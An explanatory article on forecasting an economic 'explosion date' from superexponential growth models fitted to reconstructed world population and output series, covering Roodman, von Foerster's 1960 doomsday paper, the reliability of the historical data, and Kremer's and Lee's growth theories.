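# Forecasting the date of an economic takeoff from long-run growth models fitted to historical data

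## Accelerating growth and the date at which the curve becomes infinite

Gross world product (GWP) is the inflation-adjusted value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. Researchers have estimated GWP and world population going back thousands of years, and over most of that period both grew faster as they became larger. A simple equation fits this pattern well. If the equation is extended into the future, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Nobody expects infinite output, but several researchers treat the date as a rough sign of when growth might become far faster than any on record, and some have tried to assign probabilities to it.

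### Growth rates that stay fixed and growth rates that rise

A growth rate is the yearly increase in a quantity as a percentage of its level. At a steady rate, the doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by that percentage. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, put gross world product (GWP) at $74 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. This was twice its level in 2000. A doubling in 19 years means average growth of about 3.7% a year.

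Growth is exponential when its rate stays fixed. For example, the number of people with a virus might double every week, whether ten people have it or ten thousand. World output has not grown at a fixed rate. Roodman estimated output in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion by multiplying a population of 4 million by $400 per person, a figure for bare subsistence. Output doubled between 15 and 16 times from then to 2019. If those doublings had been evenly spaced, each would have taken about 775 years.

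Growth is superexponential when its percentage rate rises as the quantity grows. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) reports that in Roodman's data, GWP growth first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. At those rates, GWP doubles in roughly 2,300, 230 and 23 years. The first tenfold rise in the growth rate took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred, so a naive continuation puts the next one, to 30% a year, within a few decades. The usual explanation for the acceleration is that more people and more output bring more new ideas, which everyone can then use.

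### The equation and its solution

The basic model has one line:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is GWP (or population), t is time in years, s is a positive constant that sets the pace, and B is the scale effect. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, g = s·y^B. B is therefore the elasticity of the growth rate with respect to y, so when y rises by 1%, the growth rate rises by about B percent of its current value. If B is 0, the growth rate is constant at s and growth is exponential. If B is negative, growth slows as y increases. If B is positive, growth is superexponential.

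In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) estimated B, the exponent relating the growth rate to output, at 0.55 from gross world product figures since 10,000 BCE. With that value, a tenfold rise in output multiplies the growth rate by 10^0.55, or about 3.5. An economy growing at 3% a year would grow at 10% to 11% a year once it was ten times as large.

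To solve the equation, put everything involving y on one side, which gives y^−(1+B) dy = s dt, and integrate from a starting level y₀ at time zero:

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − s·B·t

y = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

When B is above 0, the expression in brackets starts out positive and falls by the same amount every year, so it must reach zero. Output is that expression raised to a negative power, and it goes to infinity at the same moment, t = y₀^(−B)/(s·B). This is the explosion date. Since s·y₀^B is simply the growth rate at the start, the formula shortens to

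time left = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

Neither the level of output nor s appears in it. With B at 0.55 and growth at 3% a year, the time left is 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. Following the same curve upwards gives these figures:

| Output, as a multiple of the starting level | Growth rate per year | Years left to the explosion date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 61 |
| 10 | 11% | 17 |
| 100 | 38% | 4.8 |
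| 1,000 | 134% | 1.4 |

Each doubling of output takes a fixed share of the time left before the curve becomes infinite, about 32% when B is 0.55. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite number of years, just as a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on never adds up to more than one. Growth that follows a power law to infinity at a finite date is called hyperbolic. Growth can also accelerate forever without reaching infinity at a finite date, as in a 1988 model by the demographer Ronald Lee that Roodman cites. The explosion date therefore depends on the choice of a power law as the shape of the curve.

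Under the short formula, halving either the scale effect or the growth rate doubles the wait. The growth rate used is that of the fitted curve, which may differ from recent experience. Roodman's curve passes close to the actual level of output in 2019 but is much steeper than the economy's recent path. It reaches infinity in 2047, 28 years later, which by the formula requires output to have already been growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019. Actual growth since 2000 had averaged 3.7%. Using that rate and keeping B at 0.55 moves the explosion date to about 2069.

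### The doomsday paper of 1960

The equation was first published as a model of population rather than output. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, *Science*, 1960) begins with a population whose members do not affect one another. Each has a fixed chance of giving birth and of dying, so the total grows exponentially. Biologists usually add competition, which lowers growth per head as the population becomes more crowded, until numbers level off along an S-shaped curve. Such curves fit fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

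Von Foerster and colleagues argued that humans might differ because they communicate. In their account, people can form coalitions until the whole population resembles a single player in a game against nature, and extra members then improve everyone's chances. Their model therefore makes growth per head rise with population, N, as a₀·N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are constants to estimate from data. This is the equation above with B equal to 1/k.

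A search of reference works turned up 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The authors discarded any that seemed merely to copy another and fitted the curve by least squares, the method that makes the sum of the squared gaps between curve and data as small as possible. They got

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. The typical gap between curve and data was about 7%. For 1960 the formula gives 2.8 billion people, against an actual figure of roughly 3 billion. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a scale effect of about 1.01, so growth per head rose almost exactly in proportion to population, and each doubling used up half of the remaining time.

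The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, and the authors chose a specific day, Friday, 13 November 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the 13th was von Foerster's birthday and the choice was a joke. Cohen also pointed to the paper's own margin of error of plus or minus five and a half years.

To support its extrapolation, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" (1960) calculates that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years from the evidence available in his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These margins measure how close older data would have come to the 1960 estimate, not to an actual doomsday, and estimates can converge on a date at which nothing happens. Extended backwards, the curve puts the first lone human about 200 billion years ago, which is far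 longer than the age of the universe. The paper reports this result and attributes it to its assumption about communication, which loses its meaning so far back.

Time (1960) reported that von Foerster did not believe the population would actually become infinite, and described the equation as an attention-getting way to warn that a population growing at an accelerating rate is heading for trouble. The last part of the paper supports this reading. Von Foerster and his coauthors expected that technology would go on feeding people and that the danger was crowding, with our descendants "squeezed to death". They called for a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism to hold population steady, which in 1960 meant cutting the birth rate by about half. Rocha (2026), who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, recalls in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that von Foerster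 wanted people to limit population growth before finite resources did, and wanted to show how hopeless it is to model such a system as if its rules never changed.

The mathematics was more serious than the date. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), demographers and mathematicians wrote to *Science* calling the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and the authors defended both the equation and their conclusions from it in reply. World population stayed near the curve until about 1993, then fell below it.

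*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) gives a more useful interpretation of the result. Population cannot become infinite, so a good fit with an explosion date only 66 years away implied that a centuries-old pattern was about to end. The paper also finds that world GDP between 1 CE and 1973 followed a curve with an exponent of 2, compared with about 1 for population. In the notation used here, an exponent of 2 is a scale effect of 0.5, close to Roodman's 0.55. This is smaller than population's scale effect of about 1, but if the two curves share an explosion date, output grows at twice the percentage rate of population at every moment, because output per person is also rising.

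### What counts as a takeoff

People who forecast a takeoff may have different events in mind. The explosion date, when the fitted curve becomes infinite, is the easiest to compute, but it is the only one that cannot happen, because real output cannot be infinite. Roodman interprets it as an indication of direction, meaning that output may increase enormously, or that the system may collapse if growth undermines something it depends on, such as natural resources.

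A second meaning is the first year of explosive growth, which Davidson defines as GWP growth above 30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. At 30%, output doubles in a little over two and a half years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) also requires GWP to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, which excludes a quick recovery from a disaster that halved world output. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) still uses the 30% threshold. Statisticians could observe this event, which makes it a better target for a forecast than the explosion date. On a smooth hyperbolic curve, the two dates are close together. With B at 0.55, growth reaches 30% about six years before the explosion date (1/(0.55 × 0.30)), so an explosion date of 2047 puts the start of explosive growth at around 2041. By then the economy would be about 66 times as large as when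 it grew at 3%.

Takeoff can also mean the start of a new, faster era of growth, in a model where output never becomes infinite. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) describes two million years of world output as a succession of three growth modes (hunting, farming and industry), each with a roughly constant doubling time. Each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson took this as weak evidence that another might begin within a century, with output doubling in a matter of days. Such an era would pass the 30% threshold for explosive growth almost at once. A more modest one might never pass it. For example, a lasting rise from 3% to 10% a year would be a historic break but well short of explosive growth.

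### The outside view

An outside view is a forecast based on statistics from similar cases rather than on the details of the present one. Someone planning a kitchen renovation takes an inside view by listing the tasks and adding up the days, and an outside view by asking how long other people's renovations took. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky drew the distinction, and Roodman cites their finding that forecasts improve when people supplement the inside view with the outside view.

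Roodman sets out the inside view of world economic growth before challenging it. Even in the United Nations' high projection, population growth slows from 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100. Output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. Poorer countries have grown faster, but largely by catching up, which has to end. Together these facts suggest that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less.

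Growth has accelerated markedly at least twice, in the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and hardly anyone foresaw either. Forecasts based only on the trends of the time would have missed both, which is the case for looking further back. Roodman asks only that forecasters take the long record into account, not that they let it override everything else.

It is hard to call this an outside view, because an outside view draws on many comparable cases and there is only one world economy. Roodman instead treats successive periods of its history as repeated observations of how the growth rate changes with the level of gross world product. The resulting distribution comes from a single history, and the forecast applies it to levels of output higher than any in the data. *Explosive growth from AI automation* cites this kind of extrapolation as one reason for not holding the prediction with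 high confidence.

The forecast also depends heavily on which historical record is used. Output per person in the countries with the most advanced technology has grown steadily for about 150 years, which suggests that steady growth will continue. The longer record, in which GWP growth accelerates over ten thousand years, suggests an explosion. Davidson would rely more on the recent record for near-term forecasts, because its data are better, and give the long record more weight as the horizon lengthens. Based on the two trends alone, he would neither rule out explosive growth by 2100 nor confidently expect it.

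## Assembling population and output figures that reach into prehistory

Statistical offices began to measure national output regularly only in the twentieth century. Every earlier figure for GWP is a reconstruction, and for most of the past twelve thousand years it is an estimate of population multiplied by an estimate of annual output per person. Roodman's series, from which the explosion date of 2047 was derived, is convenient to examine because every number in it has a source or a rule.

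### Population multiplied by output per person

The population column combines four sources. For dates before 10,000 BCE, Roodman uses three figures that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960: 125,000 people in 1 million BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. The figures from 10,000 BCE to 1400 CE come from the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, which covers more dates before the Common Era than the alternatives. Figures for 1500 to 2010 come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, and those for later years come from the United Nations.

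Maddison also supplies most of the figures for output per person. He estimated it for 1 CE, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700 and 1820, then at shorter intervals, and for every year from 1950. Roodman uses these estimates, with later revisions for Western Europe, and extends them past 2010 with growth rates from the International Monetary Fund. For 10,000 BCE and earlier, he uses $400 a year, Maddison's figure for subsistence.

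That leaves many dates before 1500 with a population estimate but no estimate of output per person. Roodman fills these gaps by assuming that, between two dates for which he has both, the logarithm of output per person moved in proportion to the logarithm of population. For example, population rose 42-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, from 4 million to 168 million, while output per person rose from $400 to $467. By 1000 BCE, population had grown 12.5-fold to 50 million, which on a logarithmic scale is 68% of the way to its level in 1 CE. Going 68% of the way from $400 to $467, also on a logarithmic scale, gives an estimate of $444 per person for 1000 BCE.

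Multiplying the two columns gives GWP, here in 1990 dollars:

| Year | Population (millions) | Output per person | GWP | Origin of the output-per-person figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | $400 | $1.6 billion | Assumed subsistence level |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | $444 | $22 billion | Interpolated |
| 1 CE | 168 | $467 | $78 billion | Maddison's estimate |
| 1400 | 350 | $541 | $190 billion | Interpolated |
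| 1700 | 603 | $658 | $397 billion | Maddison's estimate |
| 1820 | 1,042 | $712 | $741 billion | Maddison's estimate |
| 2019 | 7,620 | $9,663 | $73.6 trillion | Maddison's estimate, extended with recent growth rates |

Between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, GWP rose 49-fold, and a 42-fold rise in population accounts for nearly all of that. The interpolation also makes output rise 1.04% for every 1% rise in population over this period. Fitting a growth model to this part of the series therefore amounts to fitting it to McEvedy and Jones's population estimates. Output per person matters much more after 1820, having risen nearly 14-fold since then while population rose sevenfold.

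### Which figures anyone observed

Modern censuses began in the late eighteenth century and became widespread in the nineteenth, so population figures for the last two centuries are mostly counts, though rough ones in many former colonies. For the three centuries before that, historians infer totals from partial evidence. The best case is England, where the demographers E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield worked back from the 1841 census to 1541 using estimates of births, deaths and migration. Few countries have the records to do this. Before 1500, most figures depend on judgement about how many people a given kind of economy could feed, and the $400 for prehistory is an assumption.

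Roodman's preferred version of the series contains 36 dates, 21 of them before 1500. He had to interpolate output per person for 18 of those 21 dates, or half the series.

A comparison with France shows how the interpolation can go wrong. Roodman assembled a separate series for French output per person, as a rough guide to the most productive economies of each period. Its medieval part draws on wages and prices in documents such as the records of work on Chartres Cathedral. French output per person rises by 26% between 1300 and 1400, the century of the Black Death, which fits the usual view that average incomes in Europe rose after the plague. In the world series, output per person falls over the same century, from $551 to $541, because the interpolation makes it fall with population. Roodman acknowledges the problem. The resulting error in GWP is probably modest, since even a 10% error in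 output per person is small next to the uncertainty about population.

### How McEvedy and Jones arrived at their numbers

Most of the population figures before 1500 therefore come from the atlas. Its authors acknowledged some guesswork: "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for a general audience. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane, 2021) examined how the two men worked and concluded that for most countries the figures before 1500 are little more than guesses. For Germany, they concede that there are almost no data until the late Middle Ages. For Burma, they cite a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, yet they give population figures back to 400 BCE.

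Guinnane identifies several ways in which McEvedy and Jones filled such gaps. Sometimes they worked backwards from the first census, often with suspiciously round growth figures. They gave the same growth to countries they considered similar. In their figures, Afghanistan has half the population of Iran at every date before 1900. Of the 82 countries with figures for both 1 CE and 1000 CE, 35% exactly double in population. Elsewhere they seem to have estimated how many people a given type of economy would support. This makes population a poor stand-in for economic output, because the population figures already depend on an opinion about the economy.

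They also defended their figure for 1 CE, which is about 100 million below the accepted one for 1000 CE, partly by arguing that it fits better on the exponentially rising curve that, in their view, everyone agreed on. Lowering the figure for 1 CE makes estimated growth slower before that date and faster after it. Two historians of these estimates, John Caldwell and Thomas Schindlmayr, called the reasoning dangerously circular. This is a particular problem for anyone fitting a growth curve to the estimates, because the people who compiled them introduced some of the smoothness in the data.

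The atlas can miss whole episodes of population change even where good evidence exists. It shows the population of England and Wales growing by 0.26% a year between 1650 and 1700, while Wrigley and Schofield's reconstruction shows it falling slightly.

Guinnane mainly criticizes research that compares countries, and errors for single countries partly cancel in a world total. They cancel less when many of them come from the same assumption, as with the doublings. However, errors in population estimates have less effect on average growth rates over long spans. Published estimates of world population range from 1 to 20 million for 10,000 BCE and from 170 to 330 million for 1 CE. Any pair of these estimates implies average growth of between about 0.02% and 0.06% a year over those ten thousand years, compared with nearly 1.4% in the twentieth century. Guinnane does not object to citing the atlas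 only to support the assumption that growth was close to zero until recently. The data are much weaker evidence of when growth sped up or slowed down within those ten thousand years.

### Why the published series agree

Roodman notes that estimates of world population for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement offers little reassurance because authors have largely copied, adjusted or extended one another's figures. McEvedy and Jones said that their totals match earlier ones mostly by construction. Maddison then relied on McEvedy and Jones for the period before 1500. According to Guinnane, Maddison changed only 23% of their country figures for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500. For Africa, he preferred their estimates to older ones because they "assumed a more dynamic growth process", so he chose the data partly for the growth built into them.

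The same figures reappear in HYDE, the History Database of the Global Environment, which Dutch researchers maintain for studies of land use and climate. *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene* (Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues, 2017) takes its population totals before 1950 largely from McEvedy and Jones, Maddison, and a history by Massimo Livi-Bacci. Roodman thinks Livi-Bacci copied an earlier French series.

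Where compilers chose differently, their figures can differ by far more than 30%. For 5000 BCE, McEvedy and Jones give 5 million people and HYDE gives 19 million, though the two nearly agree for 10,000 BCE, at 4 million and 4.4 million. By McEvedy and Jones's figures, population grew by about 0.004% a year in the five millennia to 5000 BCE and by 0.07% in the next five, some sixteen times as fast. By HYDE's figures, the rates are 0.03% and 0.05%. Whether growth accelerated enormously or only a little in this period therefore depends on the uncertain figure for 5000 BCE, which matters a good deal for judging whether growth accelerated before industry.

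### De Long's alternative

Before Roodman, the only GWP series reaching back a million years came from a 1998 paper by the economist Bradford De Long. He started from Maddison's figures for 1820 to 1992 and used a Malthusian argument to extend them further back. When food supply limits population, a rise in output per person should lead to faster population growth, so population growth rates can be used to estimate output per person. Between the early nineteenth century and about the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with $1,165 more output per person. De Long applied this ratio to population growth rates from Michael Kremer, whose series also begins a million years ago.

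Roodman's main objection is that the ratio comes from the wrong period. In the nineteenth century the world was escaping from the Malthusian balance between food and people, and the relationship between income and population growth may have been quite different while that balance held. De Long also used inconsistent time spans, matching output per person in 1800 with population growth over the next fifty years, but output per person in 1960 with growth over the next five. Some of the data behind the ratio were themselves imputed.

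Maddison later published his own estimates for the earlier dates. In his figures, output per person fell from $467 in 1 CE to $453 in 1000, then rose to $566 by 1500. De Long's method instead gives a rise from $404 to $494 over the first thousand years, then to $512 by 1500. This difference counts against De Long's estimates only to the extent that Maddison's are reliable, and Maddison's figure for 1000 is hardly based on direct observation either.

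De Long also added an extra quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000, equivalent to about 0.7% a year. He did this because the economist William Nordhaus had argued that standard statistics greatly understate growth by missing improvements in the quality and variety of goods. Roodman leaves the adjustment out, since goods also improved between 800 and 1800 and nobody knows by how much. Correcting only the last two centuries would make the recent acceleration look steeper than a consistent correction would.

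Both methods derive output per person from population, De Long's from its growth rate and Roodman's from its level. Output per person varied so little before 1500 that the choice of method has a limited effect, and substituting De Long's series moves Roodman's median explosion date by nine years.

### What newer releases have changed

Maddison died in 2010, and other economic historians have continued his work as the Maddison Project. Their first product, *The Maddison Project* (Bolt and van Zanden 2014), mostly revised the period before 1820. It changed the estimates of output per person in early modern Western Europe and confirmed Maddison's estimates for Asia. Roodman uses these revisions. Maddison's world average output per person for 1500 was $566, and Roodman's is $625, so one round of research on one region seems to have raised the world figure by about a tenth.

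*Maddison Project Database 2023* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2024) describes the 2023 release as covering 169 countries up to 2022. The release deals mainly with benchmarks, which are years for which statisticians have compared prices across countries to express every country's output in a common unit. They estimate other years by applying each country's growth rates to the benchmark, so any error in it carries over to those years. *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2024) explains that the project keeps the 1990 benchmark, adds one from 2011 for the years after 1990, and uses a 1909 comparison of the United States and Britain to improve the figures before 1940. The release also includes estimates for 13 countries that go back centuries before the Industrial Revolution, according to *The Maddison Project* (University of Groningen, 2024). These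 changes improve the later part of the record, but the database starts in 1 CE and does not cover the ten thousand years before.

HYDE has had three new versions since the one Roodman used, and the Copernicus Land Change Lab's *Datasets* page lists the changes. The 2023 version added radiocarbon dates for the beginning of farming in Eurasia and archaeologists' assessments for the rest of the world. The 2024 and 2025 versions mostly updated modern land use, with satellite data for Brazil and Indonesia. Klein Goldewijk (2025) also mentions updated historical population estimates in *HYDE data for the Global Carbon Budget (2025)*, but the improved dates for early farming do not measure how many people were farming.

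### Choices left to the modeller

The modeller has to decide which figures to use and how far to trust them, starting with how far back to go. Going back a million years adds only three dates, and Deevey calculated the population at each by multiplying two guesses. For 300,000 BCE, he multiplied 0.012 people per square kilometre by 85 million square kilometres of inhabited land. Hanson, whose model of separate growth modes also begins in deep prehistory, dismissed these estimates as old speculations and preferred newer figures. Roodman found the replacements no better. One, based on genetics, estimates the breeding population from which modern humans descend, which could be much smaller than the number of people alive. The other, by Kenneth Weiss, appears to contain an arithmetic error, since the density and area in the paper multiply to 9.65 million people but the paper gives half a million.

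Language is a better reason for a late start. Humans probably acquired it 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, and it let them share ideas far more easily. If growth depends on the spread of ideas, an equation with fixed coefficients should not be expected to hold both before and after humans acquired language. Roodman mildly prefers to begin in 10,000 BCE, which also excludes Deevey's figure for 25,000 BCE, a date after the arrival of language.

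Annual figures are available from 1950. Using them all gives 98 dates, 70 of them since 1950. But annual figures include booms and recessions, and output that is above its trend one year tends to grow slowly the next. Roodman's model does not include a trend that output returns to, so it would attribute the slower growth to the high level of output. Because the annual figures cover only the recent, richest decades, this would lower the estimated scale effect. Roodman therefore keeps one figure per decade, plus 2019, which makes the median explosion date 26 years earlier.

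Interpolated population figures can make a dataset seem to contain more evidence than it does. HYDE gives figures at regular intervals, and many seem to be interpolated between the dates in its sources. Suppose that two real estimates lie a thousand years apart. They provide one piece of evidence about growth, the total change between them. If someone draws a smooth curve through both and reads off a value for each century, there appear to be ten changes, all at the same steady rate. Treating these as ten observations in a statistical model makes random shocks look small and the coefficient estimates look more precise than they are. The fitted model will also tend to reproduce the shape of the interpolated curve.

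For this reason Roodman takes no population figures from HYDE and uses only dates for which McEvedy and Jones or another source has an estimate. This excludes HYDE's interpolations but not those that McEvedy and Jones made themselves. Roodman's table lists a population of 190 million for 200, 400 and 500 CE. The identical figures more likely reflect a lack of information than a population that stayed constant for three centuries.

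Roodman does take HYDE's error bands, which he uses to give doubtful figures less influence. If h is the width of the band as a fraction, each observation gets a weight of 1/(1 + 2h²):

| Year | Error band | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | ±100% | 0.33 |
| 1 CE | ±75% | 0.47 |
| 1700 | ±25% | 0.89 |
| 1900 | ±5% | 0.995 |
| 2000 | ±1% | 0.9998 |

Uncertainty bands for the years in between are interpolated linearly. Klein Goldewijk and colleagues based the bands partly on the spread of published estimates and partly on their own judgement, and attached no probabilities to them. Their text gives the band for 10,000 BCE as plus or minus 95%, but their published range for that date, from under 10,000 people to 8.9 million, matches the plus or minus 100% that Roodman uses.

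The formula comes from a rough argument about measurement error. The model evaluates each figure given the one before it, so the relevant error is the one in the change between them. If both figures are about Y and have independent errors with a standard deviation of hY, the error in their difference has a variance of about 2h²Y². This adds to the variance from real shocks to growth, for which Roodman uses Y² as a stand-in. The total is then 1 + 2h² times what it would be with perfect measurement, and he scales the observation down by that factor.

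The formula's discount is mild, leaving the figures from before 1500 with about 44% of the total weight in his preferred series. The bands also ignore errors in output per person. The assumption that errors are independent is a more serious weakness. When compilers place successive figures on a smooth curve, neighbouring errors resemble each other, and the measured changes are steadier than the real ones were. Lower weights do not restore the missing variation.

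Roodman also tested for systematic error by shifting the whole series down and then up, with the largest shifts for the oldest figures. The median explosion date moved by only three or four years. But because each test shifts all the early figures in the same direction, neither covers an uneven disagreement like the one between HYDE and the atlas, which nearly match for 10,000 BCE but differ almost fourfold by 5000 BCE.

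## Deriving the growth equation from economic theory

The growth equation fits the historical estimates well, but a good fit alone is a weak reason to extend a curve beyond its data. The forecast is more credible if economic theory explains why growth should rise with size. The usual explanation relies on ideas being what economists call nonrival, which means that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Many farmers can use the idea of a plough at the same time, even though they can't all use the same plough. Inventing the plough takes the same effort whether a thousand people or a billion use it, so a larger population gains more from each invention. A larger population also contains more potential inventors, as the economist Simon Kuznets pointed out in 1960.

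### From more people to more ideas and back

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived the growth equation from this argument. In his model, output depends on technology, A, on population, P, and on a fixed amount of land:

Y = A·P^α

The exponent α is below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Output per person is A/P^(1−α), so it falls as population grows unless technology improves.

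Kremer then assumes a Malthusian world, in which population grows when income per person is above some level m and shrinks when it is below. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, summarise what this theory implies for the time before industry. Better technology raised incomes only temporarily, and the lasting result was a larger population that was not much richer. Kremer simplifies further by letting population adjust at once, so that income per person always equals m. Solving for population gives

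P = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

If land accounts for a third of output, α is 2/3, and a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

The last assumption concerns invention. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, so technology grows at the rate r·P, where r is research productivity per person. Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, which gives

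growth rate of P = r/(1−α) × P

This is the growth equation with a scale effect (B) of 1. Von Foerster and colleagues had found almost the same value in 1960 by fitting a curve without an economic model. Since income per person stays at m, total output is m·P and obeys the same equation.

The value of exactly 1 depends on the assumption that a given number of people always improve technology by the same percentage, however advanced it already is. The economist Charles Jones proposed a more general version, in which technology grows at the rate r·P/A^θ. The exponent θ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of technology multiplies the number of people needed for another 1% advance by 2^θ. Combining this with the Malthusian assumption gives

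B = 1 − (1−α)·θ

If every invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, θ is 1. B is then 2/3 when land's share is a third. In a version of the model that includes capital and gives land a share of a tenth, B is 0.9. The scale effect stays high because a small improvement in technology supports a much larger increase in the number of inventors.

Technology might instead have accelerated by itself, with population following. Kremer calculates that this would require θ to be about −3, meaning that technology would grow eight times as fast each time it doubled. He estimates that technology had doubled since the Second World War, but growth had not risen nearly that much.

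Kremer also explains why his one-line equation must eventually fail. Population cannot adjust instantly. As technology improves faster, population has to grow faster to hold income at m, but people will have more surviving children only if income is somewhat above m. Income therefore rises gradually, and once it is high enough for birth rates to fall (the demographic transition), extra output no longer leads to a larger population.

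### Regions that lost contact after the ice age

World totals cannot separate the effect of population from that of everything else that changed over the same period. Kremer therefore looked for societies that had developed separately. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, almost ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If all four began with similar technology and population density, the region with the most land had the most people and should have advanced fastest.

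In 1500 the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Australia had hunter-gatherers, and Tasmania lacked even Australian tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The chance of this order arising at random is 1 in 24. Kremer also chose the model's one free coefficient to match the Old World's population density and calculated what it implied for the others:

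| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | People per km² in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model gets the general pattern right, but its predicted density for the Americas is less than a sixth of the estimate used here, which is itself at the low end of the published range. The comparison also covers only four regions, and larger landmasses have other advantages for farming, such as more species to domesticate. It supports the idea that population speeds up invention but cannot establish how strong the effect is.

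### Lee's model, which never reaches infinity

Kremer adapted his model from Ronald Lee's 1988 model, which also combined Malthusian population growth with technology that improves faster when there are more people. Unlike Kremer, Lee explained the faster improvement with the economist Ester Boserup's theory that crowding forces people to adopt better methods. Kremer objects that rising incomes should then have weakened the pressure to innovate, whereas income and innovation rose together for most of history.

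In Kremer's equation, the growth rate is proportional to a power of population, while in Lee's, growth rates depend on the logarithms of population and technology. A tenfold increase in population therefore multiplies the growth rate in Kremer's model but only adds a fixed number of percentage points in Lee's. This difference matters for forecasting because the solutions to Lee's equations are double exponentials, in which the logarithm of a quantity grows exponentially, so they stay finite at every date.

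Suppose a one-variable version of each model starts with output growing at 3% a year and accelerating at the pace implied by a B of 0.55. After output has risen tenfold, growth is about 11% a year on the power-law curve and 7% on the logarithmic one. After a thousandfold rise, the rates are 134% and 14%. Growth reaches 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, after about 55 years on the power-law curve and 140 on the logarithmic one. The theory of shared ideas is compatible with either curve, so it supports acceleration much more firmly than any particular takeoff date.

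### An economy with several inputs

Kremer's model has no machines or schools, and its only use for extra output is to feed more people. Roodman therefore builds a model with more inputs, using a production function that is standard in economics:

Y = A·K^0.3·P^0.3·H^0.3·R^0.1

Here K is capital such as buildings and machines, H is human capital (skills and education), and R is natural resources, which he at first holds constant. A fixed share of output goes into each of the other four inputs every year, and a fixed fraction of each wears out. Roodman took most of the shares roughly from modern world statistics:

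| Input | Share of output reinvested | Lost each year |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Capital | 25% | 3% |
| Population | 20% | 2% |
| Human capital | 4% | 2% |

The 20% for population is health spending, doubled to cover food and other necessities, and the 2% loss corresponds to a life expectancy of 50 years. The level of technology also affects how much each reinvested dollar achieves. Better technology makes further advances harder to find and leads parents to shift their spending slightly from having more children to educating them.

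Roodman gives an example of how such an economy accelerates. The economy starts with one unit each of technology, capital, labour and human capital, and produces one unit of output per year. The example leaves out depreciation and natural resources. Over the first generation, reinvestment adds one unit to every input. Doubling labour, capital and human capital is like building a second copy of the economy, so it doubles output. Doubling technology makes everything twice as productive, so it doubles output again, to 4. With four times the output, the next generation can add four units to each input, taking it from 2 to 6. Tripling every input multiplies output by nine, to 36. After another generation, each input reaches 42 and output reaches 1,764.

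Output rises 4-fold, then 9-fold, then 49-fold. If technology had stayed at one unit, output would have gone from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, which is ordinary exponential growth. Growth accelerates because technology increases along with everything else.

### Why the system explodes or decays

Wear and tear makes a second outcome possible for the economy. Suppose that in the same example a tenth of output goes into each input every year and 2% of each input wears out. When every input is 0.2, output is 0.2 squared, or 0.04. Reinvestment then adds 0.004 to each input, which exactly replaces what wears out.

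This balance is unstable. If the inputs are 10% higher, at 0.22, losses from wear also rise by 10%, but output rises by 21%. Reinvestment exceeds the losses, so the inputs grow and the gap widens. If the inputs start 10% lower, output falls by 19%, reinvestment no longer covers the losses, and the economy shrinks towards nothing.

Roodman ran his larger model twice, starting with a large population and small amounts of the other inputs. With those inputs at 0.03117, the economy stayed almost static for centuries and then exploded around 1800. He had chosen 0.03117 to produce that date. With the inputs at 0.03107, about 0.3% lower, the economy decayed. The model can therefore reproduce a long stagnation followed by a takeoff, but the timing depends on quantities that nobody could measure that precisely.

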